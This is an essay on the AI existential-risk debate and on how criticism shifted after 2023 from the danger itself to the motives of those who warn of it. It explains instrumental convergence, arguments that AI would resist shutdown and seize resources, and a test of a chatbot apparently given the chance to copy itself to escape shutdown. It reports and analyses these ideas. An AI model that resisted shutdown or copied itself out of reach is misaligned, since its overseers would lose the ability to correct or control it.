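# How critics of AI risk turned from disputing the danger to questioning the motives of those who warn of it

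## The case for AI risk and the objections critics made before 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Advocates here are people who publicly argue that AI poses this risk, whoever employs them. For years, critics mostly replied that the danger was remote or easy to manage, or that the idea of it was confused. Since 2023, many critics have instead suggested that advocates issue these warnings because of money, influence or ideology. To judge that change, readers need to know what advocates claimed and how critics first answered them.

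### The argument in five premises

Stuart Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, traces concern about AI risk to the founders of computing. Alan Turing told a radio audience in 1951 that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who builds a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own design could set off an "intelligence explosion".

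Russell, a computer scientist, did much to turn these remarks into an argument, as did the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their combined case has five steps:

1. People can build AI that is much more capable than they are.
2. The goals of such a system may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
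4. People may be unable to correct the system in time.
5. The result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Premise 1 does not require a conscious machine. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be very skilled at these without having any feelings.

Premise 2 rests on two separate ideas. The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system could in principle care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis only describes what is possible, so by itself it gives no reason to expect a bad goal. Russell gave a reason in a short 2014 statement, which appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. Suppose a system optimizes a function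 of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize this and doing so may achieve slightly more of it. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Omohundro is the main source of premise 3. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, he describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot cannot play chess once it is switched off, so it rates shutdown as a very bad outcome and will act to prevent it. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

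The chess robot example draws on economic theory. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and never be better off. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove its own inconsistencies. It would come to resemble the rational agent of economics textbooks, which picks whatever action best serves its goals and protects those goals from change.

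Bostrom generalized the idea and named it instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep gathering resources to check again and again that it had really made 32. But Bostrom was more careful than Omohundro. He disliked the word "drive", pointing out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one serves most people's aims. He saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs. And he allowed that an agent with powerful rivals might not find expansion worthwhile.

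Turing had thought that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. Under premise 4, people cannot rely on this. If premise 3 holds, a capable system has a reason to disable the switch, and people may not discover that its goals are wrong until they try to change them. Good's intelligence explosion would leave them less time to respond.

Step 5 is strictly the conclusion, but it needs its own support because a machine that escapes control might not hurt anyone. Bostrom argues that people are potential threats to such a system and are also made of matter it could use. An agent whose goal is to compute digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as this yields more digits, but it will stop if it expects more digits from a world without people.

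Advocates also describe other routes to catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish misaligned goals from accidents and deliberate misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. Misuse requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with its own goals. But they find that the literature gives more prominence to misaligned goals, and most of the early objections concerned those.

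### What critics said before 2023

Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the objection that the danger is too far off. He told an interviewer in February 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he spent no time on stopping AI from turning evil, just as he spent none on overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work on it productively. Ng was disputing premise 1, or at least its relevance to anyone alive. He reasoned that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did.

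Russell replied that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066, few people would call it too soon to act. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He answered the bolder claim that human-level AI is impossible by saying that people who make it seem to accept the rest of the argument. He compared them to a bus driver who admits he is heading for a cliff but promises that the fuel will run out first.

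Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years" is out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long human testers take to finish it. Its original results showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer and found some abilities still improving exponentially. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work, a company will be better off with only AIs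 doing its research than with the best human researchers and no AI. Even if this forecast is wrong by decades, Ng's estimate would still be too long.

Other critics objected that machines have no drives. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that natural selection gave some primates a taste for domination, and that nothing comparable has shaped computers. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, likewise argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

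Pinker and Bostrom both hold that goals are separate from intelligence, the idea behind premise 2, but they disagree about premise 3. Pinker asked why a system would ever want to disable its safeguards, and the advocates' answer does not depend on instinct. In Russell's version, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down even if it does not mind dying, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it. Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. When Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the concept behind this argument.

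The advocates have the better answer to the objection that AI lacks a survival instinct, because their argument never assumed one. How strongly AI systems would seek to survive is a harder question. Survival may be useful for most goals without every system pursuing it at any cost. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the leading informal defense of instrumental convergence nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish a version strong enough to support the advocates' argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that advocates need substantial further assumptions, which they have not yet supported, to get from the usefulness of survival to catastrophic resistance to shutdown.

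Experiments have not settled this. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it a company email saying the chatbot faced shutdown because the company no longer shared that aim, and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most prominent advocates, took the result as a sign that such systems want to survive. The article argues that the researchers had all but told the chatbot what to do. Both readings have some merit, because the setup was contrived but also gave the model a goal and no survival instinct, as in the situation Omohundro had described.

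Many people's first thought is that someone could pull the plug, and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said so at a conference in 2016. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he asked whether humans would not notice a dangerous machine and start turning off the computers. He described a race between people pulling plugs and an AI copying itself from one computer to the next as a movie. His argument disputes premise 4. Pinker had disputed it more carefully a year earlier, when he argued that progress was slow enough for engineers to add safeguards at every stage, as they had with cars and table saws.

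Russell answered the off-switch objection in one line: "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that." But he thought the switch might still work if designers built the system to accept it. A robot that aims to serve human wishes but is unsure what they are has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person reaching for it is a sign that the robot is about to do something unwanted. Russell and his colleagues proved results of this kind for simple cases.

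Schmidt himself was less dismissive in print. In *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidt and Thrun (2016) called the doomsday scenarios worth "thoughtful consideration" and noted that Google was studying how to ensure that people can interrupt an AI system. By December 2024, Schmidt still relied on people being able to unplug AI systems, but he no longer took that ability for granted. In *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, Confino (2024) reported him saying that people should think seriously about unplugging systems that can improve themselves, and should make sure those systems cannot counteract the attempt.

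In his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence is a bundle of abilities with no common scale for ranking a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, and calculators beat everyone at arithmetic. Kelly added that designs involve trade-offs, so no single mind will be best at everything, and that hard problems such as aging need years of experiments however clever the thinker. He also found "zero evidence" that AI was improving exponentially.

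If Kelly is right about the scale, premise 1 needs more careful wording, but it still holds. To be dangerous, a system only has to beat people at whatever matters for gaining and keeping control, such as planning, persuasion or breaking into computers. His point about experiments is stronger, since it gives a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would change the physical world overnight. His point about exponential growth described 2017, and METR's measure has since grown exponentially. The growth is uneven, as he might have predicted. Newsroom America notes that models do best where a computer can check the answer and remain weaker on matters of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

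### The groups in the dispute

The same few groups appear throughout the later argument about motives. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that several industry leaders have put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25% while continuing to build. Independent researchers, among them Russell and the staff of METR, study the technology from universities and nonprofits. Campaign groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, press governments and the public to act; one of its employees, Risto Uuk, is a co-author of the paper by Swoboda and colleagues. Donors pay for much of the research and campaigning. The largest is Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. AI ethics scholars, such as Timnit Gebru, focus on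 harms AI already causes, including biased outputs and lost privacy. Some investors in AI companies, notably Marc Andreessen, have attacked the warnings in public.

### Arguments about the danger and criticism of motives

An argument about the danger is a claim about what AI systems can do, what they will do, or what people can prevent them from doing. Ng's remark about translation programs is an example. If it is right, premise 1 is less likely to be true, whoever issued the warning he was answering.

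Motive criticism discounts a warning by claiming that the person giving it is motivated by money, status, power or ideology. In 2023 Gebru described talk of existential risk as a diversion tactic by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. That may be true of those people, but it doesn't directly address any of the five premises, and it doesn't apply to someone who gives the same warning and owns no shares.

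The same person often makes both kinds of claim, so sorting critics into two camps on this basis would be a mistake. Some critics made both well before 2023. In a talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), Ng said that he saw no clear path to sentient AI and that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

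## How criticism turned to motives from 2023 to 2026

Several critics in the 2010s, including Ng, had already written about the people giving the warnings as well as about the machines. In 2023, criticism of motives became more prominent and shifted mainly to companies, which many critics accused of frightening the public for profit. Earlier critics had mostly described advocates as sincere believers in a bad idea.

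### Motive criticism before 2023

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, compared the belief in coming superintelligence to a religion, with an end of days and an all-powerful being. He included both enthusiasts who welcomed a takeover by machines and people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk who feared one. He argued that religions have often asked people to make sacrifices to a god when the real beneficiaries were its priests. He saw the same pattern in automatic translation, where the software learns from the work of millions of human translators who get nothing for it, while most of the money goes to whoever runs the computers. The public overlooks the translators because companies present the software as a mind of its own.

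On the danger itself, Lanier also argued that if somebody worked out how to print cheap drones that kill people, it would make no difference whether terrorists or an AI program controlled them, because the drones do the killing and society would have to deal with them either way. That is a fair point about drones, but it is weaker against the advocates' case, in which the system can plan around whatever controls people set up. Lanier did not accuse the believers of bad faith, and wrote that many of them were great people.

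Two years later the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk that separated the two kinds of criticism. In the published text, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), he imagines robed strangers coming to the door to announce that a UFO is on its way. Someone taking the "inside" view listens to their reasons, while someone taking the "outside" view notices their robes, remote compound and unison speech, and concludes that they are a cult however good their reasons sound.

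Cegłowski began with the inside view and raised eleven objections. He argued that greater intelligence does not guarantee control over less intelligent creatures, since Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. He also argued that a clever machine might not be ambitious, since his brilliant roommate mostly played World of Warcraft. Another objection was that AI was succeeding because engineers poured data into fairly simple networks, and he saw nothing in those networks that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. This last objection has held up poorly, given how quickly AI models are improving at AI research.

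Cegłowski turned to the outside view only after that, for listeners who still found the advocates' arguments persuasive. He called AI risk "Religion 2.0", remarked that its believers naturally needed money, and complained that rich men in the industry thought they were Batman. His favorite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI. People still share the talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recounts both its cat example and its comparison to religion.

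In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) offered a psychological explanation for technologists' fear of AI. Elon Musk had described an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because their own companies pursue growth and ignore the damage. He considered but rejected a more cynical theory, that technology companies were spreading fear to distract people from their trade in personal data. If that were true, he argued, Mark Zuckerberg ought to be giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang concluded that the fears were "probably genuine".

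The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that this kind of argument can be used against anything. Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, and Hollywood has a harassment problem, but nobody infers that the climate is safe. He added that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took an interest later. Alexander is right that a resemblance between companies and an imagined machine is no evidence about real machines. He was less fair in suggesting that Chiang had no other argument, because Chiang had also said that "superintelligence" was too vague to support any particular prediction, and that the techniques behind the best Go-playing program were no use for cooking eggs.

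*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) gives a rough picture of critics' arguments shortly before the change. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and an advocate, classified 35 objections. Most concern the technology or the timing, such as the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that people can always turn it off, or that it is too far away. No heading covers marketing, regulatory capture or donors' money, although "opportunism" appears among the insults he collected from critics.

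People who warn of AI risk also questioned their critics' motives. In the same paper, Yampolskiy compared people in the AI industry who dismiss the risk to tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe. He argued that researchers whose salaries and stock options depend on AI will find it very hard to accept that AI might be dangerous.

### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilization, and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not be making such decisions.

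Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter in the first days, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. The Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) that executives of the major AI companies did not. According to Fortune (2023), Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

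Altman did sign the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on May 30. It was a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with academics such as Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. IT Brew (2023) noted the absence of LeCun, who led the company's AI research, although Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, had signed.

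The May statement weakened Chiang's reason for rejecting the cynical theory. In 2017 he could point out that one of the technology executives with the most to gain from a distraction was not warning anybody. In 2023 the heads of three frontier companies signed a warning that no longer mentioned a pause, while they continued to build AI. Meta's absence is a problem for any theory that the warnings serve the whole industry, but it does not help explain why the other three signed.

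Politicians had also begun to listen. Two weeks before the May statement, Altman had urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. Once warnings could lead to laws, many more people had a reason to ask who wanted those laws and why.

### The first reactions

Critics questioned motives within days of the March letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It quoted Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, as saying that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". But Mitchell also objected to the proposal itself, because she thought it was unclear which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4. Her co-author Emily Bender, a linguist, drew attention to the institute's longtermism, the view that improving the far future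 is a key moral priority of our time. Bender also denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was about to.

That same month, Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". This charge of commercial motive became much easier to make when Altman, who had not signed the March letter, signed the May statement.

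Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing, though he told the magazine that most of the signatories meant well. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz said the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that the campaign might be connected to executives' calls for regulation. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said by contrast that many people in the field had worried privately, and that for some industry leaders the statement was a "coming out".

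Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) includes several more reactions. The journalist Natasha Lomas observed that executives were happy to discuss extinction together but much more reluctant to discuss the harm their products were already doing. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, accused "software people" of wanting attention and also flatly denied that AI could cause extinction. The writer Robert Bateman recalled that Altman had talked a few weeks earlier about leaving the European market over proposed transparency rules. Bateman's point is the strongest of these because it compares what a signatory said with what he did, but it concerns only one signatory.

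None of these critics said much about the five premises, perhaps partly because reporters were collecting tweets and short quotations within a day or so. A remark about someone's motives fits into a tweet more easily than an argument about whether machines will resist shutdown.

### Marc Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen's essay of about 7,000 words, *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared in June 2023 on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that he wrote it because he felt a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and he could not let it continue. Much of the essay concerns jobs, inequality and online speech, but one part deals with the idea that AI might kill everyone.

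Early on, he uses a model that goes back to the economist Bruce Yandle to divide those who want to regulate AI into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the cause, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. But he writes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and promises to consider the arguments on their merits.

In this brief argument, AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and evolution has not prepared it to fight for survival. It "doesn't have goals" because it is not alive, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Pinker, Zador and LeCun had made similar arguments, and the advocates' reply to them, that Omohundro's chess robot is not alive either, also applies here.

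Andreessen's argument is stronger when he asks what would falsify the advocates' hypothesis and how anyone would know that a danger zone was close. He says the advocates mostly had no answer. Researchers have since begun to offer partial answers, such as METR's measurements and the shutdown tests.

Andreessen finds the advocates' position so unscientific and extreme that he says he will do "something I would normally not do and question their motives as well". He suspects that people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to advertise the importance of their work, and he quotes John von Neumann's jibe at Robert Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He says that professional AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". He describes the whole movement as an apocalyptic cult that has drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors, including, until recently, Sam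 Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The charge about credit has some basis. Executives who say their product might end humanity and then build it as fast as they can owe the public an explanation, and Andreessen is right to tell readers to watch their actions. The charge about pay is weaker. Most people who study any danger full-time are paid to do it, and by the same standard readers should discount Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. Critics can make the cult charge against anyone else, including a volunteer with no product or grant. Together, the three charges can be used to dismiss any advocate, whether the warning is true or false, so they can't help a reader decide which it is.

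Despite his tone, Andreessen agrees with advocates elsewhere in the essay that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, and he mentions bioweapons. On misuse, he mainly disputes the remedy, because he thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI are the right response.

Andreessen's essay is a good example of how criticism changed. He knew that attacking motives was no substitute for an argument, and he supplied one. But he spent only a few sentences on whether an AI system could have goals, and several paragraphs describing people who warn of AI risk as a cult.

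### Later peaks

The dispute intensified again whenever governments seemed ready to act. In late October 2023, around the time President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* made a milder charge, that the "doomers" might be sincere but companies were exploiting their fears.

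In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The political arm of Hendrycks's center co-sponsored the bill, and opponents pointed out that he had also helped found a company that sold AI safety services. He gave up his stake in the company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

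The charge gained official backing in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and in October his AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. A resignation in September 2026 revived the charge that warnings about AI were marketing.

### How far criticism shifted

No known study counts how often critics have questioned motives or compares the share before and after 2023. The closest studies measure the warnings. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that language of warning and danger became more common in coverage of AI after ChatGPT appeared, and that more articles mentioned "AI risks" without specifying which ones. Critics therefore had more warnings to react to, and the warnings were vaguer. But *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which analyzed news from 27 countries, found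 that existential risk made up only a small part of the coverage, so the dispute over motives has been a fairly small part of AI news.

Two other studies address related questions. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed early signatories of the March letter about why they had signed. The interviews show what motives the signatories reported but do not measure what critics said about them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the witnesses represented the technology industry, and she examines how their accounts of AI favored some kinds of regulation over others. Her subject is industry influence, which critics of the warnings often complain about, but she does not count the complaints.

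Without such a count, the evidence for a shift comes from individual cases. These support the view that criticism of motives became more prominent after 2023 and focused more on money and regulation, but not the stronger claim that critics stopped disputing the danger.

Ng disputed the timing in 2015, complained about hype in 2017 and accused companies of manufacturing fear in 2023. Two months after that accusation, he was arguing about the danger again. He reported that he had given GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and failed to trick it into using the function. One informal test of a 2023 model is weak evidence about more capable successors, but Ng was testing the model's behavior rather than questioning anyone's motives.

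LeCun has been the most consistent of the three. In 2019 he argued that AI had no survival instinct. In 2023 he called the concerns of Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, "preposterous", and added that slowing AI down could itself lead to catastrophe. In October 2024 he was still saying that the best language models were less intelligent than a house cat, which disputes premise 1. A year later, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to run a largely automated cyberattack, LeCun told an alarmed senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. In the same message he called their studies dubious, so he was still disputing the evidence as well as attacking the motive.

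Andreessen comes closest to fitting the stronger claim. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months after his June essay, he called "existential risk" one of the names for a long campaign to demoralize society. He also argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, but he added little to his earlier case that AI cannot have goals.

Other critics kept arguing about the danger, and some became more rigorous. In 2025, Swoboda and colleagues selected three main popular arguments against worrying about existential risk. One is that the subject distracts from present harms. The other two concern the danger itself, and hold that the real threat comes from what people do with AI and that people will have many chances to intervene before a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues also found hardly any scholarly work that argued systematically against existential risk. Thorstad's 2026 critique of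 instrumental convergence is work of that kind, and it does not depend on anyone's motives.

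## What a speaker's motive can and cannot show

Thorstad's critique of instrumental convergence would be no better or worse if an AI company had paid for it, because anyone can read it and check the reasoning. But when a company describes what an unreleased model did in internal tests, outsiders mostly have to take its word, so it makes sense for them to ask what the company stands to gain. Philosophers have studied both situations, and their work helps to separate fair criticism of motives from unfair criticism.

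### Attacks on the speaker

An ad hominem reply targets the speaker instead of the argument. Logic textbooks usually call it a fallacy, but *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) distinguishes several forms and argues that it is sometimes reasonable. The abusive form attacks a person's character, especially their honesty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, someone rejects Thompson's proposal for a wetland because police arrested her last year for hunting without a license, even though her plan may still be very good.

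Most textbooks define a circumstantial ad hominem as the charge that someone holds a position out of self-interest rather than because of good evidence. Krabbe and Walton use the term more narrowly, for the charge that a position conflicts with the person's other commitments, and they call the charge of self-interest a "bias" attack. Suppose a politician argues for going to war. A critic who points out that he used to be a conscientious objector is accusing him of inconsistency, while one who points out that he has just bought a lot of stock in an arms manufacturer is accusing him of bias.

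Critics have accused people who warn about AI of both bias and inconsistency. Andreessen alleged bias when he said that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and Bateman alleged inconsistency in a remark about Altman and the European transparency rules.

Poisoning the well is a more extreme version of the bias attack, in which the critic claims that the speaker is too dogmatic or dishonest to be trusted about anything. Walton (2006) analyzes it in *Poisoning the Well* as a tactic for silencing an opponent. Calling a movement a cult can have this effect, because listeners may treat even a member's best arguments as further signs of indoctrination.

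Even a fair charge of bias can leave someone with nothing acceptable to say. Krabbe and Walton imagine Wilma, who sits on the board of a coal company and joins a discussion of acid rain. If she says the problem is exaggerated, her critics will accuse her of protecting the company. If she says it is serious, they will ask why she works for a polluter. The head of a frontier AI company is in a similar position. Critics can call his warnings marketing and his reassurances self-serving, and if he warns and keeps building, they can call him a hypocrite.

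Krabbe and Walton think it is reasonable to bring up Wilma's job, especially if she has concealed it. She then has to answer the challenge, but it must be possible for her to do so satisfactorily, for instance by citing an investigation from an independent agency. By this standard, critics may fairly demand an explanation from Altman, as long as some answer could satisfy them.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock argues that real accusations of bias almost never have the form "she profits, so she is wrong". One of his examples is a climate scientist whose slide said that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock asked about it, the scientist said he wanted his audience to scrutinize such criticism, which is good advice.

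Hitchcock's reading fairly describes many critics of AI warnings, including Andreessen, who separately argued that AI has no goals. But listeners may take more from an accusation than the accuser intended. According to Audrey Yap, who studies ad hominem arguments and bias, unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant.

### Arguments and testimony

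In *God in the Dock*, C. S. Lewis uses the name "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are wrong. He named it after the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and heard his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

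Lewis's example is a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his figures. His psychology becomes relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, when his wishes may help explain the mistake.

Lewis also noticed that both sides can question each other's motives. Andreessen and Yampolskiy each blamed salaries for the other side's views. Both may be right about the effect of salaries, but neither remark helps anyone decide whether a capable machine would resist shutdown.

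But the bank example only works because other people can look at the accounts. If the man has locked them away and offers only his word, his habit of wishful thinking matters. He is then giving testimony, which listeners accept because they trust the speaker. An argument, by contrast, gives them reasons they can examine for themselves. The Fallacy Files, a reference site on logic, illustrates the difference with celebrity endorsements. Payment can make an endorsement worthless, but an argument is equally good whether or not the person making it gains from it.

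The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows how much facts about a speaker can affect whether it is reasonable to believe them. If a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical theorem, it is more reasonable to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than a nine-year-old. Similarly, a driver resting in a parked car with her eyes closed has some reason to believe someone who describes the passing traffic, until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

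Motive is therefore fair evidence about several kinds of AI warning, including experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, unpublished results, and claims about models that outsiders cannot use. The industry leaders who put the probability of catastrophe at 10 to 25% did not derive the figure from a calculation that others could repeat, so anyone who adopts it is trusting their judgment. Similarly, readers of Anthropic's report on the automated cyberattack did not have the company's records. LeCun's suspicion of Anthropic's motives was therefore relevant to how far they should trust the report, although it could not show that the report was false.

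Motive matters less when researchers publish the details of a test. Critics of the shutdown experiment could read the chatbot's instructions and object to them, so they did not have to speculate about the researchers' funding.

Many warnings combine argument with testimony. An executive might explain why most goals give a system reasons to avoid shutdown, then add that his company has privately seen worrying signs of this. A listener who distrusts him can set aside the claim about private signs but still has to answer the argument.

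### How much a motive should count

A speaker's motive can weaken testimony without making it worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford that treats an argument's strength as a matter of degree. They measure it with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is real (the prior), and then an expert warns of it. How much the listener should change their mind depends on how likely the expert was to give the warning if the danger is real and how likely if it isn't.

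A disinterested expert warns with probability 0.8 if a danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. If the danger is real in 20 of 100 possible worlds, the expert warns in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the 80 safe ones. Half of the 32 warnings are correct, so a warning should raise the listener's belief in the danger from 20% to 50%. The same method gives the results for other experts.

| Expert | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief after the warning |
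|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 24% |
| Would warn either way | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Pays a price for warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 71% |

Suppose the prior probability of danger is *p*, and an expert warns with probability *a* if the danger is real and *b* if it is not. After a warning, the probability of danger is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), so the ratio of *a* to *b* determines how far belief moves. The expert who profits from warning is more likely to warn of a real danger than the expert with no stake, but would probably have warned even if there were no danger, so the warning carries little information. The expert who stands to lose by warning stays silent half the time even when the danger is real, but hardly ever raises a false alarm, so a warning from this expert is strong evidence.

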